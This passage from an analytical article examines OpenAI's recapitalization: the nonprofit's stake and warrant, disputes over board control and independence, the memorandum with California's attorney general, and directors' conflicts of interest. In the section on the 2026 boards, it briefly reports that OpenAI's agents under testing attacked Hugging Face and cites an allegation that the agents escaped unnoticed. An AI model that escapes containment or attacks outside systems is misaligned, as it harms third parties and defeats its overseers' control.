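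The nonprofit also received a warrant, which OpenAI says entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the nonprofit gets. Starting from $500 billion, a tenfold rise means a company worth about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime. The warrant therefore restores some of what the nonprofit lost when the caps were removed, but only above that valuation. In the illustration above, it would add nothing between $1.35 trillion and $5 trillion, a range in which the old claim was already worth more than the shares. OpenAI's explanation doesn't include the number of shares the warrant covers, so its value beyond that point is hard to estimate.

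OpenAI said that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. It did not name the advisers or publish their analysis with the announcement.

In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that "no independent appraiser confirmed" that the nonprofit had received fair value. Their claim goes too far if it means that nobody independent of OpenAI examined the price. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Attorney General Kathy Jennings retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser "to fully analyze the proposed transaction". One of her stated aims was to ensure that the recapitalization was financially fair to the nonprofit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that she hired Moelis's analysts and outside lawyers to support the state official negotiating with OpenAI.

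Jennings presumably would not have dropped her objections if Moelis had told her the price was badly wrong. But her announcement doesn't give a valuation or report what Moelis concluded. The commitments she lists cover control, safety and the nonprofit's access to OpenAI's technology and staff, but not the size of its stake. Helping a state negotiate is also a different job from certifying a price. Aguilar and Bracy would have had a stronger argument if they had complained that the public could not see an independent valuation, which was a good reason for the coalition to request one again in May 2026.

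### The stake before a public offering

The most recent published value comes from the nonprofit's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained. According to the newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit began that year with about $14 million on hand, and by 31 December its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same breakdown as the Times, $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

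Those rights are presumably the warrant, which would then account for about 16 percent of the total. The $130 billion announced in October covered only the shares, so the comparable gain over the two months was about $10 billion. If the nonprofit still held 26 percent of the company, the shares' new value implies a company worth roughly $540 billion.

The Times said the stake had almost certainly become more valuable in 2026, as OpenAI's valuation kept rising. New shares may, however, have diluted the nonprofit's percentage. If they made up a tenth of the enlarged total, for example, a 26 percent stake would become 23.4 percent. If the buyers paid a fair price, the sale would not reduce the value of the nonprofit's stake, because the company would have their cash, but the nonprofit would have a smaller claim on later growth. Aguilar and Bracy still put the stake at 26 percent in July 2026.

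Very little of this wealth has reached the public. The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, although it held the new shares for only the last two months of that year. Most large American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets annually, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks, but OpenAI would not tell the Chronicle when it would spend the money.

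The coalition also worried that almost all the assets depend on one company. In January 2026 it planned to press the nonprofit to diversify in case AI valuations collapsed. Diversifying should be easier once the shares trade publicly. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed for an initial public offering. Aguilar and Bracy mention a possible valuation of $1 trillion, at which an undiluted 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion.

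The coalition could use a stock-market price to value the nonprofit's shares, but not to judge whether the 2025 exchange was fair, because the claim the nonprofit gave up would have gained value from the same growth, and the market can't price a claim that no longer exists.

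## The dispute over whether the nonprofit is really in control

The two sides of this dispute often mean different things by control. OpenAI has mostly defended the nonprofit's legal power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The coalition has mostly doubted that the people who hold this power are independent enough to use it when doing so would cost the company money. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar argument in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, writing that the nonprofit "formally holds a controlling interest" but that the enterprise had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

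### The powers OpenAI described in May 2025

OpenAI's lawyers set out the legal case in a letter to Bonta dated 15 May 2025. The nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including a change of mission or a sale of the company. The lawyers wrote that most of the nonprofit's own directors were independent, and listed eight, including Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft had no seat on the board. It gave up a nonvoting observer's seat in July 2024 after less than a year.

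The coalition treats the events of November 2023 as proof that the nonprofit cannot control the company. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever", because it added five independent directors within months, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. They rejected as "outrageous" the petitioners' suggestion that employees had backed Altman to protect their financial stakes. A former employee who signed the staff letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that the lawyers' denial was false. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at the time, and people had "millions of dollars on the line". One anonymous person can't speak for hundreds of colleagues, but the share sale did give them a strong reason to want the company to survive.

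The episode is awkward for the coalition too, because it suggests that a more independent board wouldn't necessarily do better. The 2023 board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it, but had to reinstate him within days because most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

OpenAI's lawyers cited as a precedent Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla is a good example of a charity running a commercial business, so it helped them answer the claim that OpenAI was violating its tax exemption. It is less helpful on control, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary, while outside investors and employees own most of OpenAI's.

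### What the company's directors must weigh

Those outside owners matter because, as OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged, Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the company's mission, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and the shareholders' returns.

The capped-profit company's operating agreement, as quoted by Obsolete, gave the duty to the mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". If holding back a lucrative product would serve the mission but hurt investors, the agreement put the mission first. Under the statute alone, a PBC director could reasonably decide either way, and the nonprofit's power to fire that director would not change the director's duties while in office.

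Enforcement is also weak. Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance these interests, and according to Obsolete, legal scholars can't find any case in which a court has held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission. The nonprofit could sue as a large shareholder, but only if its directors wanted to.

Tyler Whitmer, a lead author of Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete he was glad the nonprofit would be able to hire and fire directors, but he called this "a far cry from the direct control" it already had. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, was more hopeful. In *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025), an interview recorded the day after OpenAI announced its new plan, she said there was something to celebrate, but she wanted to see how OpenAI would define the nonprofit's control and "what's going to back that up".

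### The coalition's objection and its remedy

The coalition objected that the same people would run both the nonprofit and the for-profit. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters after the October 2025 deal. Orson Aguilar said the coalition's biggest objection was that the nonprofit still operated "under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees".

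Directors who sit on both boards must give weight to shareholders' returns in running the PBC, and then judge for the nonprofit whether they gave the mission enough weight. This conflict comes partly from the new structure, because until October 2025 the nonprofit's board ran the business directly and had no separate duty to balance the mission against investors' returns.

OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit and the company have the same mission, so a director's duties to each usually agree, and that directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing. This defense is reasonable for most decisions, but it fails when the mission and the shareholders' interests diverge, which is when nonprofit control is supposed to matter.

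The coalition originally proposed transferring assets to independent charities, which would not have put independent people in charge of the technology. A charity that receives money or ordinary shares gains no say over which models OpenAI releases. The petitioners wanted the price to cover the right to direct OpenAI, so they were in effect asking for fair payment for the loss of control. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the whole remedy, arguing that the claims behind it were unfounded.

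By July 2025 Aguilar and Bracy were asking for both an independent charity to hold the assets and an independent board to exercise control. The structure that OpenAI adopted in October allows both, because the right to choose directors comes with a special class of shares, Class N, while the nonprofit's financial stake is in ordinary shares. As Aguilar and Bracy pointed out in 2026, the nonprofit could dispose of its entire stake "at any time and still control the board". Doing so would also remove one of its conflicts of interest, since owning 26 percent of the company gives the nonprofit a financial reason to want it to grow quickly.

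But moving the money would not change who sits on the nonprofit's board. The coalition would need a separate remedy for that, such as requiring that most of the nonprofit's directors have no role at the company.

### The memorandum's terms

OpenAI and Bonta agreed on the details of control in the memorandum of 27 October 2025, published by the California Attorney General (2025). These are the main terms:

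| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and needs the nonprofit's written approval to change it. | The nonprofit's board can approve a change. |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security issues, PBC directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. | Directors still balance all three interests on other matters. |
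| Safety committee | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it, and its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. | Other members can sit on both boards. |
| Board membership | Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair will serve only the nonprofit. Most PBC directors will be independent. | All the other directors can serve on both boards, and the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. |
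| Notice | The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material weakening of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. | The attorney general gets time to object but no express veto. |

The term on safety decisions is the most important, because it restores the mission's old priority for at least some decisions. It also goes well beyond what OpenAI's lawyers offered in May, when they described the three-way balance with no exception for safety. The memorandum does not fully define "safety and security issues", though it says they include all the safety committee's actions and decisions. A director could presumably argue that a dispute over, say, advertising or lobbying falls outside the exception.

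The Class N shares give the nonprofit sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC also needs its written approval to sell itself and, with limited exceptions, to issue other stock that can vote for directors. New investors therefore can't simply outvote the nonprofit, as Aguilar and Bracy had feared in 2025. The nonprofit's board can, however, give up the Class N shares. That would probably count as a change of control and require notice to the attorney general, but a board made up mostly of PBC directors would still make the decision.

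Some smaller terms help the nonprofit in practical ways. The PBC must give it reasonable access to research, models and staff free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. A new independent charity would not automatically inherit this arrangement. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, but outside lawyers and the PBC's own chief compliance officer provide it.

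### How Not For Private Gain judged the deal

In a November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Apart from the safety terms, the group saw some promise in oversight by the attorneys general. They could now check OpenAI's conduct against specific commitments and would meet its leaders regularly, so they might supervise it more actively than before. But the nonprofit had given up day-to-day management of the business, and outside safety its main power was now to choose who would manage it.

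The group shared the coalition's worry about the overlapping boards. If the directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, it wrote, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". It doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep their two roles apart.

Its other concern was that the nonprofit does not hold the firing power alone. Shareholders can also remove a PBC director by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. This looks like a modest threat for now. If each share carries one vote, the nonprofit has 26 percent of the votes, and removing a director it supported would take about nine-tenths of the rest. The other shareholders could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft's 27 percent. The nonprofit would also appoint the replacement. But the nonprofit's voting protection weakens as OpenAI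 issues new shares, and it would weaken much more if the nonprofit sold its stake.

Not For Private Gain proposed five things to watch over the following year:

1. whether directors took their dual loyalties seriously
2. whether the nonprofit appointed a new, independent director with relevant expertise
3. whether it hired an independent and qualified chief executive
4. whether the safety committee got full-time staff and expert help
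5. whether OpenAI became more open with the public

The committee has broad formal powers, but its members are part-time directors, and the coalition thought it unrealistic to expect them to supervise a company of thousands of employees by themselves.

### The boards in 2026

The nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI follow human interests. He also advises a US government center that evaluates AI models. The foundation said he would also join the safety committee and attend meetings of the PBC's board as a nonvoting observer. It called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate and wrote that its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge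 prevailing assumptions.

The coalition was more skeptical. Its *OpenAI Report Card* counted two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, as serving only the nonprofit. The coalition suspected the appointment was a public relations move after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also noted that two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards that same month.

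The memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. The coalition still accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The appointment certainly meets the version published by the Delaware Department of Justice, which just requires two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board.

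Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, they would need the votes of four of the other nine to remove someone from the PBC's board. They have more influence over safety, because both are on the committee that can halt a release, and Kolter chairs it. OpenAI has therefore put its most independent directors where the nonprofit's powers are strongest. The coalition is right that the Foundation did only what it had promised, but Christiano is the kind of expert that Not For Private Gain had asked for.

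It is too early to know whether the committee will use its powers. The attack on Hugging Face happened before Christiano joined, and it came from models that OpenAI was testing, not from a release the committee had failed to stop. Still, the memorandum lets the committee review safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment. The California Department of Justice's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If Bonta proves this, it will be hard to argue that the nonprofit's oversight was working well in July.

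When Aguilar and Bracy addressed investors' concerns in 2026, they stressed the extent of the Foundation's legal power. They warned that a nonprofit with almost complete control over the board's composition might one day put its mission ahead of the share price. The coalition had been arguing to Bonta that such a nonprofit was unlikely to do so. The two positions are compatible, since the Foundation could have this power even if its current leaders were reluctant to use it. But in warning investors, Aguilar and Bracy conceded much of what OpenAI's lawyers had said about legal control.

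### Cerebras and other alleged self-dealing

The coalition's most concrete example of a conflict is OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* reported that OpenAI would use 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computing power, built in stages through 2028. The coalition puts the contract at $20 billion, close to the figure in a later report, The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*. That report added that OpenAI would receive a stake in Cerebras.

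According to Russell, Cerebras lists Altman, D'Angelo, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, so his stake matters less, but the other three could gain personally from OpenAI's spending. The coalition told Bonta that their holdings triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity may approve a deal in which one of its directors has a material financial interest.

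The section may not apply, because it covers transactions in which the charity itself is a party, and the buyer here was presumably the PBC. A conflict of interest also doesn't show that OpenAI paid too much or chose the wrong supplier. OpenAI said it wanted faster responses from its models, which is an ordinary commercial reason for buying such hardware. The public has no account of whether Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision, and Russell reports no reply from OpenAI to the coalition's letter.

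D'Angelo's stake is a problem for OpenAI's broader argument because its lawyers had named him first in their list of independent directors. The list also included Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. According to the coalition, Taylor's other company, Sierra, is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Under the memorandum, an independent director of the PBC must have no interest that could compromise the director's judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board", so D'Angelo's and Taylor's own colleagues decide whether they qualify. A director can have an outside investment, especially a small one, and still judge fairly, but a test applied by colleagues is unlikely to reassure skeptics.

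Altman has the largest outside interests. The coalition reports that he holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him in May about conflicts of interest, noting that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. As a senior colleague, Brockman might otherwise question Altman's investments, but he appears to share in some of them. Several state attorneys general then asked the SEC to examine such conflicts before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

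### The evidence in Musk v. Altman

Some of this information came out through Musk's lawsuit. The verdict of 18 May 2026 was based on the time limit for suing, so neither side can fairly cite it as settling whether the nonprofit is in control.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt defended its structure at trial, promising evidence that the Foundation remained in control and was doing good work, according to NPR's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). His colleague Sarah Eddy told the jury that no testimony or evidence showed OpenAI's leaders committing to keep the business a nonprofit, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes her calling the Foundation "probably the best-resourced non-profit in the world". That may be true, but the Foundation's wealth is little evidence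 of its independence.

Former directors testified that they removed Altman in November 2023 over a pattern of behavior involving his honesty, candor and "resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so." The former directors had lost a bitter fight with him and were not neutral witnesses, but they had been his overseers and were testifying under oath.

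The coalition put more emphasis on a text thread from the days after Altman's dismissal, in which he and three Microsoft executives discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* takes its title from how Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, reacted to the name of Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. In its May 2026 press release, published by the Economic Security Project, the coalition said the messages raised serious questions about whether Microsoft had "hand-picked" the board.

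That claim goes beyond the messages, which show Microsoft giving its opinion of candidates but not choosing them. OpenAI's lawyers had also already told Bonta that Microsoft never controlled the company. But the thread better supports the coalition's more general complaint, because it shows a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed discussing with his company's largest investor who should supervise him when he returned.
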